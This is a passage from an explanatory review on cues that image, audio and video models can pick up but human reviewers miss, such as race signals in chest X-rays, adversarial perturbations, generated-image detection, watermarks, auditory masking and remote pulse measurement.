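For the cropping tests, the team divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares. Blacking out any one square barely affected performance, with AUCs of 0.90–0.91. Models that received only one square reached 0.87–0.88 with a square from the top row, 0.81–0.82 from the middle row and 0.60–0.75 from the bottom row. According to the published paper, a single square was usually almost as good as the whole image, but that is a fair description only of the top row. In another test, AUCs were 0.68–0.74 for images showing only the lungs and 0.85–0.87 for images with the lungs removed. The signal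 is therefore widespread but uneven. Saliency maps, which mark the areas a model relied on, did not consistently highlight any one part of the anatomy.

### Later explanations

The signal for race may lie partly in the overall mix of greys. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, replaced each of 298,827 chest X-rays with a count of how many pixels had each grey level, which removes all shapes and positions. A set of decision trees still predicted race from these counts with an AUC of 0.77. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, that is a d′ of about 1.0, compared with about 2.7 for an AUC of 0.97. Grey levels alone therefore carry a signal, but a much weaker one than the full image.

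The mix of greys depends on both the patient's body and the settings staff use to take and process the X-ray. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that these settings affect race prediction, and that correcting for them makes models less likely to miss disease in some groups. One important setting is the view, meaning whether the beam passes through the chest from front to back or back to front. Hospitals often use portable machines and the front-to-back view for patients who are too ill to stand. If one racial group has more of these X-rays, a model can use the view as a clue to race.

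*RadDiff* (2026) also points to factors other than biology. The researchers trained a classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, picked the White and Asian patients it classified with the highest confidence, and used a program to describe how the two groups' images differed. This method can suggest what the classifier relies on but cannot prove it, because images that differ in one way often differ in others that the description leaves out.

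Acquisition settings probably don't fully explain how models predict race from medical images. Gichoya and colleagues found that models could still predict race when trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital site, though staff could have used the same machine differently for different patients. The available evidence fits a mixture of anatomy, health and hospital practice, but nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

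### Sex in retinal photographs

Retinal photographs, also called fundus images, show the blood vessels and the optic disc at the back of the eye. *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs* (Poplin et al., 2018) describes a model that predicted patients' sex from these images with an AUC of 0.97, although ophthalmologists knew of no sign in them that indicated sex.

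Later results were lower. Korot and colleagues (2021) reported an AUC of 0.93, but their model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% when they tested it on data from elsewhere. Munk and colleagues (2021) reported an AUC of 0.80 for fundus images from everyday practice. So some of the accuracy probably depends on the camera, the patients or the quality of the pictures. Even 78.6% is well above the 50% expected from guessing if the sexes were equally common.

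Part of the signal is anatomy that people can measure. Delavari and colleagues (2023) used a sex classifier to suggest 14 possible differences between male and female retinas, then tested them on new data in two rounds, and five held up. For example, men's eyes had longer vessels with more branches and a darker area around the optic disc. Ophthalmologists can also learn to identify sex from retinal images more accurately, as a later section describes.

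The retina may also show signs of race. *Not Color Blind* (2021) reports that a network predicted race from black-and-white maps of the retinal vessels. The researchers also tested versions of the maps reduced to thin lines.

Multimodal chat models have done much worse when asked directly about such traits. In *LMOD+* (2025), four old versions of LLaVA with no training for the task identified sex from eye images with 50–51% accuracy, no better than guessing. As with contrast patterns, a model may encode a trait that it cannot report, so these scores do not rule out that the trait influences its other answers.

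### What each kind of experiment can show

The designs used in this research support different claims:

| Result | Is the information in the image? | Does diagnosis use it? | Is it too faint for people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier predicts the trait on new images | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| A classifier predicts the trait from a disease model's features | Yes | Possibly | Not tested |
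| Removing the trait from the features makes diagnosis worse | Yes | Probably, unless the disease changes the image in a similar way | Not tested |
| Untrained experts cannot name the trait | Not tested | Not tested | Possibly, but they may never have learned it |
| A classifier succeeds on filtered images that people cannot recognise | Yes | Not tested | More likely |

For their main results, Gichoya, Poplin and their colleagues trained models specifically to predict race or sex, which no hospital would normally ask a diagnostic model to do.

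### Do diagnostic models carry and use the trait?

Models trained for other purposes carry information about race. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to find disease on chest X-rays, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its features. The AUC was 0.80–0.86. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, used a similar method and got an AUC of only 0.64. They had kept only frontal X-rays and one image per patient, and had flipped and rotated the training images. These choices may have reduced the racial signal. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 on data from another hospital and hardly affected diagnosis.

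General-purpose image encoders also capture information about a patient's race. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested six encoders on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, including CLIP, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and captions. Simple classifiers trained on the encoders' features distinguished Black from White patients with AUCs of 0.71–0.90. A multimodal model could therefore pick up racial cues from its encoder even if its developers never meant it to read X-rays.

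To find out whether diagnosis depends on such information, researchers can remove it and see what happens. Kim and colleagues did this with 230,697 chest X-rays, the same six encoders, ten kinds of finding and 24 patient traits. For each trait, they subtracted the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from it, then retrained the classifier that detects the finding. They defined dependence as the resulting loss:

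$$\text{dependence} = \text{AUC}(X) - \text{AUC}(\tilde{X})$$

where *X* stands for the original features and *X̃* for the features after the subtraction.

| Trait | AUC for predicting the trait | Loss in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to read from the features than sex or race, but it affected the diagnoses far more. This makes sense because heart failure often causes the findings that the classifiers were meant to detect. How easily a trait can be read from a model's features is therefore a poor guide to how much the model relies on it.

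The small loss for race does not prove that race has no influence. The subtraction removes only linear information, and a small neural network could still predict race from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.91. A classifier more complex than the simple ones in this study could use this remaining information.

AUC can also hide harm to one group. Suppose a model's scores for healthy and diseased patients form normal curves one standard deviation apart, which gives an AUC of 0.76, close to the averages in this study. With the cut-off halfway between the curves, the model misses 31% of diseased patients. Now suppose there are two equally large groups with the same rate of disease, and the model lowers every score in one group by 0.23 standard deviations. That group's miss rate rises to 39%, but the overall AUC falls by only about 0.0015, as small as the loss Kim and colleagues measured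 for race. There is no evidence that their classifiers behaved this way, but if they did, a test based on AUC would barely detect it. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) likewise traces group differences to using one decision threshold for everyone.

There is better evidence that some diagnostic classifiers use age and sex. In *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026), removing both traits from an encoder's features made disease detection worse in all 12 combinations of model and disease. This result alone is ambiguous, because glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, so removing signs of age could also remove real signs of glaucoma. Sharma therefore paired each diseased patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex, so that age and sex no longer helped to predict who was ill. If the features for age also carried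 real signs of disease, removing them would still make detection worse in these pairs.

Matching mostly removed the losses in accuracy, and none that remained was larger than 0.005 AUC, the smallest loss the test could reliably detect. The classifiers had apparently been using age or sex as a shortcut. In one retinal dataset, a glaucoma classifier built on the eye encoder RETFound still lost accuracy when pairs were matched on age alone, but not when they were also matched on sex. Sex, which ophthalmologists do not normally see in a retina, was therefore affecting its predictions.

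Sharma trained these simple classifiers on research datasets, and they are not products in use at hospitals. The chest X-ray results also appear to differ from those of Kim and colleagues, who found that removing information about sex barely reduced performance. Kim and colleagues averaged over ten findings and used a different set of patients, so both results could be right. Whether a model uses a trait depends on the disease, the training data and how developers adapt the model. In a small glaucoma dataset where the healthy patients were younger, fine-tuning RETFound left its AUC unchanged but nearly doubled the link between age and the glaucoma score in healthy eyes. When Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed the linear signals for sex, race and age from chest X-ray features, the rate at which classifiers called ill patients healthy differed less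 between age groups.

### Is the signal too faint to see?

The most direct comparison with experts is in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Three radiologists looked at 480 chest X-rays and estimated each patient's sex, age group and race. They did well on sex, much less well on age, and only slightly better than chance on race. CheXzero is a model that learned from X-rays and their written reports. A simple classifier trained on its features identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

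The classifier had learned from labelled examples, but the radiologists had no training or feedback for the task, and they do not normally look for race in X-rays. Their poor scores show that reviewers like them would miss the trait, but do not explain why. The cue could be too faint for them to perceive, or clearly visible but unfamiliar.

The high-pass images are better evidence of a sensory limit, though they are not conclusive. The models identified race from images in which radiologists could make out no anatomy, so training in ordinary anatomy would not have helped. But on an office monitor with 40 pixels per degree, patterns of 4.5 pixels per cycle appear at about 9 cycles per degree, which the eye can resolve easily. Whether people could see them depends on how much contrast the filter left. People might also learn to sort the images by texture without recognising them as X-rays.

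The 4 × 4 images suggest another explanation. Each has only 16 grey squares, which anyone can see when enlarged. An AUC of 0.63 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, so the patterns for different groups overlap heavily. The difficulty here is probably less in seeing the squares than in learning how to weigh them. A computer learns this by comparing many thousands of labelled images, and no radiologist gets that kind of practice.

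The racial signal in X-rays is therefore probably a mixture. Some of it may be too faint to see, some is visible but unfamiliar, and some consists of small average differences that are useful only when a program combines many of them. Giving radiologists the 2AFC test described earlier before and after training, and again with higher contrast, could show how much of the signal they can learn to see.

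### What this means for a clinician

Gichoya and colleagues conclude that human oversight is "of limited use" for recognising and mitigating this problem. Radiologists are not usually given the patient's race and cannot identify it from the image, so they could not tell if a model made more mistakes for one racial group.

Radiologists can still catch individual mistakes. If a model reports a clear chest and the radiologist sees fluid around the lung, the radiologist can overrule it without knowing anything about race. Mistakes in borderline cases are harder to catch, because a model that slightly lowers its scores for Black patients will turn some borderline scans into negatives that each look reasonable. Knowing the patient's race would not help much, because the radiologist would not know what score the model would have given the same scan without the racial cue.

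The pattern is also hard to notice from experience. At the earlier example's miss rates of 31% and 39%, a clinician who saw 20 diseased patients from each group would encounter, on average, about six misses in one group and eight in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital would need nearly 500 diseased patients from each group. It would also need to know each patient's race and correct diagnosis.

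Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with radiologists on 666 X-rays and found that the model's rate of missed disease differed more between demographic groups than the radiologists' did, especially between Black women and White men. The set was small, so the figures for Black women depend on few patients.

A gap in performance between racial groups does not prove that the model uses race. Kim and colleagues found that diagnostic AUC differed between racial groups by an average of 0.069, and removing the linear signal for race left the gap almost unchanged. They suggest that the groups differed in how common the findings were and how they appeared on the scans. A hospital that removed racial cues from its model could therefore still have unequal error rates, and would need to compare the model's errors across groups to find out.

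## Experiments with image changes too small to notice

In the medical studies, nobody controlled how strong the cue was. Other researchers have changed the pixels of an ordinary photograph by a known small amount and compared the effect on a model with the effect on people.

### How the research began

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that slight changes to a photograph could make an image classifier name the wrong object. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. In the best-known one, made soon afterwards, a classifier labelled a panda as a gibbon. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports that the change to each pixel was less than one grey level out of 255, too small for an ordinary 8-bit file to store. People see no meaningful structure in the change when it is magnified.

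A change that fools one classifier often fools others that have a different design or were trained on different images. This is hard to explain if each classifier has its own random faults.

### Patterns that predict labels but that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the classifiers were picking up real patterns in the data. Training rewards anything that predicts the label, so if a faint texture predicts "cat" as well as ears and a tail do, a classifier will learn the texture too.

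They define a feature as any number *f*(*x*) that can be calculated from an image *x*, such as how furry it looks, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst small change δ from a permitted set Δ:

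$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

Suppose a feature averages 0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs, and an image change too small to notice can move it by 1. The feature helps a model tell cats from dogs in ordinary photographs, but such a change can take a typical cat from 0.3 to −0.7. Ilyas and colleagues call this a useful, non-robust feature.

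They tested the idea by altering training sets, mainly CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of ten kinds of object. In the first experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by a classifier that resists small changes, then trained a new classifier on them in the ordinary way.

| Training images | Training method | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy after worst-case small changes |
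|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Original | Designed for resistance | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Rebuilt | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% |

Spread evenly, these changes would move each colour value by only about one level. Changing the training images alone raised accuracy under attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so much of the weakness came from the data. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about ten percentage points, which fits the idea that the discarded patterns were useful, though rebuilding the images may also have lost other information.

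In the second experiment, the researchers changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier gave it a chosen label, then recorded that label as the correct one. To a person, the new training set looked full of wrong labels. The researchers trained new classifiers on it and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. They also repeated the test with photographs of nine groups of animals from ImageNet, a much larger collection.

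| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, each class given the next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every picture of a cat had the label "deer". A classifier that learned from the visible animals would call real cats deer and get every answer wrong. But 43.7% of the answers on CIFAR-10 were correct, compared with 10% for guessing, and only 16.2% followed the visible content. The faint changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of deer.

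A model's accuracy can thus depend partly on patterns that its reviewers do not use, and a standard accuracy test will count this as success. Ilyas and colleagues add that explanations of such a model cannot be both faithful to it and meaningful to people. They used image classifiers that are now old, so the same is plausible for current multimodal models but not demonstrated.

### Bugs, leaks and artefacts

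The theory does not explain every adversarial example. Nakkiran made small changes that fooled a classifier but taught a new one nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular model. Goh found that some visible content had leaked into the randomly labelled training set and could account for a small part of the accuracy of the classifier trained on it. Leakage does not explain the 43.7% accuracy, because the visible content in the training set behind that figure pointed to the wrong answer.

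Researchers also disagree about what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are small details tied to the larger shapes and textures that people use, while others are artefacts of data collection. A model that relies on the details may work well on pictures from a new source, but one that relies on artefacts will probably fail.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, asks whether people miss these patterns because their eyesight is too weak or because they cannot grasp a pattern spread across a whole image. It also asks whether people would use the patterns if they could recognise them. The training-set experiments tested only classifiers, so they cannot answer either question.

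### Do the changes affect people?

Elsayed and colleagues showed photographs to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by scrambled patterns that cut short visual processing. The participants then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The researchers had changed the pixel values in some pictures by up to 32 levels to make classifiers give the wrong answer. As a control, they added the same changes upside down, so that the changes were just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture.

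People made more mistakes with the upright changes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later analysed the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the spread between people, was 0.66, a moderate effect. In another test, people were shown an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and asked to choose between cat and dog. Neither answer was correct, but they chose "dog" more than half the time.

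The researchers deliberately made these changes large enough to notice. With unlimited viewing time, the typical altered picture did not fool people, although 50 participants in a later cat-and-dog test still made more mistakes with upright changes (13.5%) than with the control (8.9%). Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that such large changes may simply cover important parts of the picture.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a classifier had labeled pictures. In their first experiment, 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns and chose between the classifier's label and a random alternative. They chose the classifier's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. People also did better than chance with handwritten digits that a classifier had misclassified.

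Many of these images were not subtle. The classifier's "bagel", for example, was a round golden blob, and some digits had 14% of their pixels changed. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, a 2020 reply by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, found that people's agreement with the classifiers fell to near chance in experiments that controlled for the choice of pictures and answers. People may have matched colours and rough shapes without seeing the pictures as the classifiers did.

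Veerabadran and colleagues ran the closest test of subtle changes. In three experiments with about 390 people each, participants looked at two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given object, such as a cat. The largest change to any colour value was 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. In one experiment, for example, one version of a photograph of an omelette was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck".

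In all three experiments, people's choices leaned the same way as the models', averaging roughly 3 to 7 percentage points above 50%. Even 2-level changes had a small but reliable effect, with Cohen's *d* of 0.18 to 0.20. At this size, people in the cat-or-truck experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a neural network not used to prepare the pictures made it 85.3% of the time.

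### Why a reviewer would still notice nothing

If we treat these choices as an ordinary 2AFC test, 52% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.07 and 85.3% to about 1.5. Telling 52% from 50% with an 80% chance of success takes about 4,900 choices. The researchers could pool choices from hundreds of participants, but a single reviewer making 100 such choices a day would need about ten weeks.

A reviewer's task also differs from that of the participants, who compared two versions of a picture side by side and answered a question that its main content could not settle. A reviewer normally has one version and wants to know whether the model's answer is right, which the visible content is usually enough to decide. People made few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single pictures, even with 16-level changes. As with the butterfly photograph, a reviewer could reject an obviously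 wrong answer without discovering what caused it.

People may choose one version of an image slightly more often without being aware of any difference, so a subtle change could bias close judgements unnoticed. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that altering a photograph of a politician might make them look more trustworthy, though they did not test this. Even if the effect on each viewer were too weak to matter, it could add up across millions of viewers.

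### Was the change really imperceptible?

Papers often call a change imperceptible because it stays within a numerical limit, without testing whether people can see it. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used such limits. A fifth of these assumed without evidence that the limits matched human perception, half followed earlier papers, and the rest gave no justification. In the study's own tests with people, none of the usual pixel measures matched human perception.

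One common measure of the size of an image change squares the change in every pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root. By this measure, changing one pixel by 250 levels is as large as changing 62,500 pixels by one level each. Changing the one pixel could put a white dot on a black coat, which is easy to see, while changing the 62,500 could make a 250-by-250-pixel photograph very slightly brighter all over, which nobody would notice without the original.

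*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight shift or rotation, which people hardly notice but which changes many pixels by a lot. The two-pixel shift of the butterfly photograph is one such change. Limiting the largest change to any one pixel doesn't solve the problem either. The earlier calculations showed that stripes that differ by one grey level can be visible or invisible on a plain background, depending on their width.

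Measures based on human perception work better. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared images using the features of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and these distances correlated closely with people's judgements (*r* = 0.94). *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) tested people directly in a pilot discrimination experiment before calling its changes imperceptible.

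Even a measured threshold applies only to similar viewing conditions. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) tested a light that alternated slowly between two brightness levels 3% apart. Researchers usually consider colour differences of this size too small to see when nothing is moving, but 98.67% of participants noticed the flicker.

### Telling generated images from photographs

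AI-generated images provide a test without deliberate alterations. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?*, You, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to tell real photographs from the output of image generators. Most were right more than 98% of the time. As a check, the team also tested classifiers on telling apart two sets of images from the same generator, and accuracy fell to 50–51%, about what guessing would give.

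Nineteen graduate students with machine-learning experience took similar tests on large 4K monitors and could zoom in. The classifiers did much better than the students at finding the real photographs. When asked to tell apart the output of two good generators, the students scored close to chance even with reference images, while the classifiers scored 86–99.7%. Like the radiologists asked to name a patient's race, the students had far less practice than the classifiers, so their scores do not prove that the differences were too faint to see.

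The differences between real and generated pictures extend beyond a few odd details. A classifier given only the central 16 by 16 pixels of each picture was still right 99.8% of the time. Accuracy dropped when You and colleagues kept only the coarsest patterns, up to about ten cycles across the picture, which suggests the generator had learned large-scale structure well.

Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) found in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* that some large-scale differences remain. Their classifiers could still separate real from generated faces after the team shrank whole pictures from 256 by 256 pixels to 16 by 16. Accuracy fell close to chance only at about 4 by 4, a size at which people can no longer make out the face either. The two studies used different generators, which may explain why they disagree about coarse structure.

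A reviewer is more likely to use a general multimodal model than a classifier trained for one generator. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues (not the team that studied chest X-rays) gave 19 models the same task that 1,667 adults had done in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026). The models and the adults judged one portrait at a time as real or AI-generated, after seeing four labelled examples.

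| Observer | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.8% | 3.13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.6% | 3.41 |
| Adults in their 20s | 88.5% | about 2.4 |
| All adults | 85% | – |
| Adults in their 60s | 65.9% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | – |

Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 generated portraits but also called 22.7% of the real photographs fake. If it had favoured neither answer, its d′, a measure of sensitivity, would give an accuracy of about 96%. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to answer "real" and missed about 13% of the generated portraits. With different labelled examples, each model averaged about 92% accuracy.

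If 100 of 10,000 portraits were generated, Claude Fable 5 would flag about 2,350 at these rates. Only 4% of those flags would be right, compared with about 37% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A reviewer would have to sort the flagged portraits by eye, a task the models do better than people. The models' stated reasons are little help, because Kim and colleagues found that the reasons matched the models' verdicts even when the verdicts were wrong.

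People's accuracy also depends heavily on the pictures. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) chose difficult examples from the image generator Midjourney, and 165 people averaged only 54% accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that people often do no better than chance at spotting deepfakes. The 85% result used portraits generated in July 2025, so people may find newer ones harder to spot.

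Machines have limits too. Kim and colleagues note that specialised detectors become less accurate with images from unfamiliar generators or after later editing.

### Watermarks that only a program can read

Developers sometimes add an imperceptible watermark to an image, for instance to show that it came from a particular generator. The watermark is a slight pattern in the pixels that a matching program, the decoder, can read. The decoder in *Pixel Seal* (2025) correctly read essentially every bit of the hidden message in unaltered images, 95% of the bits after geometric changes, and 91% after a combination of alterations.

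Watermark designers use the limits of human vision. The method in *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026) puts more of the signal into textured areas, where the texture helps hide it. To show the watermark in print, the researchers had to subtract the original image and multiply the difference by ten. Reviewers who receive only the watermarked image can't do this, so they need the decoder.

Some developers do test whether people can see the watermark. *SynthID-Image* (2025) reports that Google used pixel measures only for rough comparisons and relied on human raters. Google trained the raters with examples of common faults and considered the watermark invisible if they did not report significantly more faults in marked images than in unmarked ones.

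Having people rate marked and unmarked images is much better than relying on a pixel limit, but the result depends on the number of ratings. Suppose raters found faults in 10% of unmarked images and 12% of marked ones. With 500 ratings of each, the difference would be only about one standard error, and the test would usually miss it. The developer would call the watermark invisible even though it caused a visible fault in one out of 50 images.

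*MT-Mark* (2025) instead uses ColorVideoVDP, the program that predicts visible differences, because ordinary image measures can miss slight colour shifts.

A multimodal model might also respond to a watermark. If many of the generated pictures in its training data contained one, the model could learn to associate the pattern with whatever those pictures usually showed. A reviewer can detect the watermark with a decoder, but to find out whether it affects the answer, they have to run the model on the same image with and without it.

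## Sound, video and sensor bands outside human hearing and sight

Reviewers who check recordings, videos or sensor data can miss a cue because a louder sound masks it or because it lies in a band that humans cannot sense. These problems are rare in still images.

### The quietest sounds people can hear

Engineers measure the strength of a sound as a level in decibels (dB), which compares its pressure *p* with a fixed reference, *p*₀, of 20 millionths of a pascal:

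$$L = 20\log_{10}\frac{p}{p_0}$$

Adding 20 dB multiplies the pressure by ten. ISO's *Acoustics — Normal equal-loudness-level contours* (2023) lists the levels at which listeners aged 18 to 25 with healthy ears detect a pure tone half the time:

| Frequency | Hearing threshold (dB) |
|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 78.1 |
| 100 Hz | 26.5 |
| 1,000 Hz | 2.4 |
| 3,150 Hz | −6.0 |
| 8,000 Hz | 12.6 |
| 12,500 Hz | 12.3 |

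People can hear some tones outside the usual limits of hearing, 20 Hz and 20,000 Hz, if the tones are loud enough. To be heard, a tone at 20 Hz needs about 16,000 times the sound pressure of one at 3,150 Hz. People can hear a 10 Hz tone at about 96 dB, according to *Should Limit Values Be Set for Infrasound Caused by Wind Turbines?* Above the upper limit, Ashihara, Kurakata and colleagues (2006), in *Hearing threshold for pure tones above 20 kHz*, found that some listeners could hear a 24,000 Hz tone at 88 dB or more, but obtained no thresholds at 26,000 Hz or above.

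People's hearing at high frequencies declines with age. Škerková, Kovalová and colleagues (2022), in *Extended high-frequency audiometry*, tested 316 people who had no known hearing problems and did not work in noisy places. The median hearing threshold at 1,000 Hz was only 5 dB higher in people aged 55–64 than in those aged 18–24. At 12,500 Hz it was about 60 dB higher, a thousandfold difference in sound pressure. Nearly everyone in the youngest group could hear a 16,000 Hz tone at some volume, but only about half of the oldest group could. An older reviewer may therefore miss a high-pitched cue that a younger colleague hears easily.

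A reviewer can make a quiet sound audible by turning up the volume. Suppose speech plays at 60 dB over a 100 Hz hum that is 45 dB weaker. The hum reaches the reviewer at 15 dB, below the hearing threshold of 26.5 dB at that frequency. Raising the volume by 15 dB brings the hum to 30 dB, so the reviewer could hear it in a quiet room when the speech pauses.

### How loud sounds hide quieter ones

Turning up the volume does little to make a masked sound audible, because the sound that covers it gets louder too. The inner ear works roughly like a row of overlapping filters, each responding to a range of frequencies called a critical band. A strong sound can mask a weaker one in the same band. Painter and Spanias (2000), in *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio*, put the width of these bands at about 100 Hz for frequencies up to 500 Hz, and at about 20% of the centre frequency above that.

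Noise masks tones much better than tones mask noise. In one example, a narrow band of noise at 80 dB hides a tone of up to 76 dB at the same frequency, but a 1,000 Hz tone at 80 dB hides the noise around it only up to 56 dB. That is about the level of quiet conversation, so anybody could hear some masked sounds if they played alone.

Masking also spreads to neighbouring bands, mostly towards higher frequencies. It continues for 50 to 300 milliseconds after a loud sound stops and covers the 1 or 2 milliseconds before the sound starts.

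MP3 and similar formats use masking to save space. The encoder splits a recording into short frames and each frame into frequency bands, then estimates how much added noise the sound in each band would hide. It stores each band with just enough precision to keep the rounding noise below that level. Around the 1,000 Hz tone, the noise has to be 24 dB weaker than the tone. Each extra bit lowers rounding noise by about 6 dB, so four bits are enough there, compared with the 16 a CD uses per sample. Painter and Spanias cite an estimate that about two bits per sample would make most music sound identical to the original, though part of that saving comes from removing redundancy.

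Compression therefore removes some cues that a reviewer would not have heard anyway. It also adds noise that its designers meant to be inaudible, but that still reaches a model given the compressed file. A model could in principle learn to recognise the compression format from this noise, much as image encoders can reveal JPEG settings.

### What a speech model receives

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the input of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Software first converts every recording to 16,000 samples per second. For every 10 milliseconds of audio, it then measures the strength of the sound in 80 frequency channels over a 25-millisecond window. Whisper receives the resulting grid of numbers, not the sound wave. Newer models may use other formats, so reviewers need to check which format the model they oversee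 uses.

A digital recording needs at least two samples per cycle to capture a frequency, so audio sampled at 16,000 Hz contains nothing above 8,000 Hz. Most young adults can hear sounds as high as 16,000 Hz. A reviewer who plays the original file might hear a faint 10,000 Hz whine and wonder why the model ignored it, when conversion had removed it before the audio reached the model. Playing the converted version would show that the whine is missing.

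Below 8,000 Hz, the model may receive more than the reviewer hears. None of the steps that Radford and colleagues describe removes sounds because louder ones would mask them for human listeners. Engineers often simplify human hearing to 25 critical bands across the whole audible range, while Whisper has 80 channels below 8,000 Hz. A masked sound may therefore fall in a different channel from the louder sound that hides it. If a loud bang hides faint sounds for the next 300 milliseconds, the grid still records about 30 sets of measurements during that time. However, Whisper may not use any of this additional information.

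Speech models also add details that nobody could have heard in the recording. Early versions of Whisper often added speakers' names to transcripts because many transcripts in the training data included them. These names were plausible but almost always wrong. Radford and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model further on transcripts without names. A reviewer who assumed that the model had detected an inaudible cue would have trusted a name that it had only guessed.

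### A pulse in a video of a face

Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the skin, which changes how much light the skin reflects. A camera records this as a tiny change in colour. Verkruysse and colleagues introduced the idea of measuring heart rate this way in 2008, according to *Mobile Imaging Solutions for Medical Diagnosis* (2026).

Averaging makes the pulse measurable. Suppose it moves the skin's value in a video by *A* = 0.1 grey levels above and below the mean, and each pixel has independent noise of σ = 4 levels. For *n* pixels and *F* frames, an ideal observer who knows the rhythm has

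$$d' = \frac{A\sqrt{nF/2}}{\sigma}$$

The 2 appears because the average square of a sine wave is half its peak squared. Over ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second, or 300 frames, d′ is 0.3 for one pixel and 31 for 10,000 pixels of skin. On medium grey, the change is about 0.17% of the brightness. In the earlier calculation, even the most visible stripes needed 0.42% to be seen, and the eye is worse at detecting a broad, even change. The camera's noise acts as dithering, which keeps rounding from erasing the change.

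Programs often separate the pulse from disturbances that affect all the colour signals, such as a turning head or a flickering lamp, by comparing those signals. The red, green and blue signals each contain a different mixture of pulse, movement and lighting. Independent component analysis searches for combinations of them that vary independently of one another, one of which should be the pulse.

Heart rate estimates from face video can be accurate in good conditions. *Mobile Imaging Solutions for Medical Diagnosis* cites a method with an error of 2.2% compared with an electrocardiogram, or about 1.5 beats per minute at a heart rate of 70. The error depends heavily on the videos used for testing. *Robust and Generalizable Heart Rate Estimation via Deep Learning for Remote Photoplethysmography* (2025) calls two common test sets, PURE and UBFC-rPPG, relatively simple because their lighting and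 surroundings vary little. A low error on these sets does not show that a method would work on an ordinary video call. A third set, MMPD, is much harder. It shows 33 people with a range of skin tones sitting still, turning their heads, talking or walking under four kinds of light.

The length of the clip matters too. *Design, Implementation and Evaluation of a Real-Time Remote Photoplethysmography (rPPG) Acquisition System* (2025) estimates heart rate from 10 seconds of video at a time. Miscounting by one beat changes the result by 6 beats per minute, so a program has to measure the rhythm more precisely than it could by counting whole beats.

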